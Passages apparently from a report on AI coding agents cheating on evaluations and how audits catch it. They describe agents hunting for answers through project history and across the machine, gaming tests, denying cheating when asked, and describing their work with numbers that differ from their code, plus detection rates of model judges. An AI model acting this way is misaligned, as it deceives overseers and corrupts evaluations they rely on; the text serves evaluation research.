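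Removing the answers does not stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, first in the project's history, then in the files that store that history, and finally across the whole machine. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this habit from training environments that did leak answers.

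A transcript audit can catch the widest range of cheats, because it can reveal a copied answer even when the answer is correct. Its accuracy depends on the task. In ImpossibleBench, model judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 42% to 50%. In one case, the judge accepted an agent's explanation that code contradicting the task kept the software compatible with older versions. If 10% of passes are cheats and an audit removes 60% of them without any false alarms, about 4% of the remaining passes are cheats.

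Human reviewers can miss cheating too. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected, but reviewers can't count the cases they missed. Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for review. When AISI tested five models on security tasks, most of those that cheated would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

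An auditor also has to compare the agent's description of its work with the work itself. The Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating at first looked like false alarms to peralice, because the model's descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. With the numbers it described, the solutions would have been honest.
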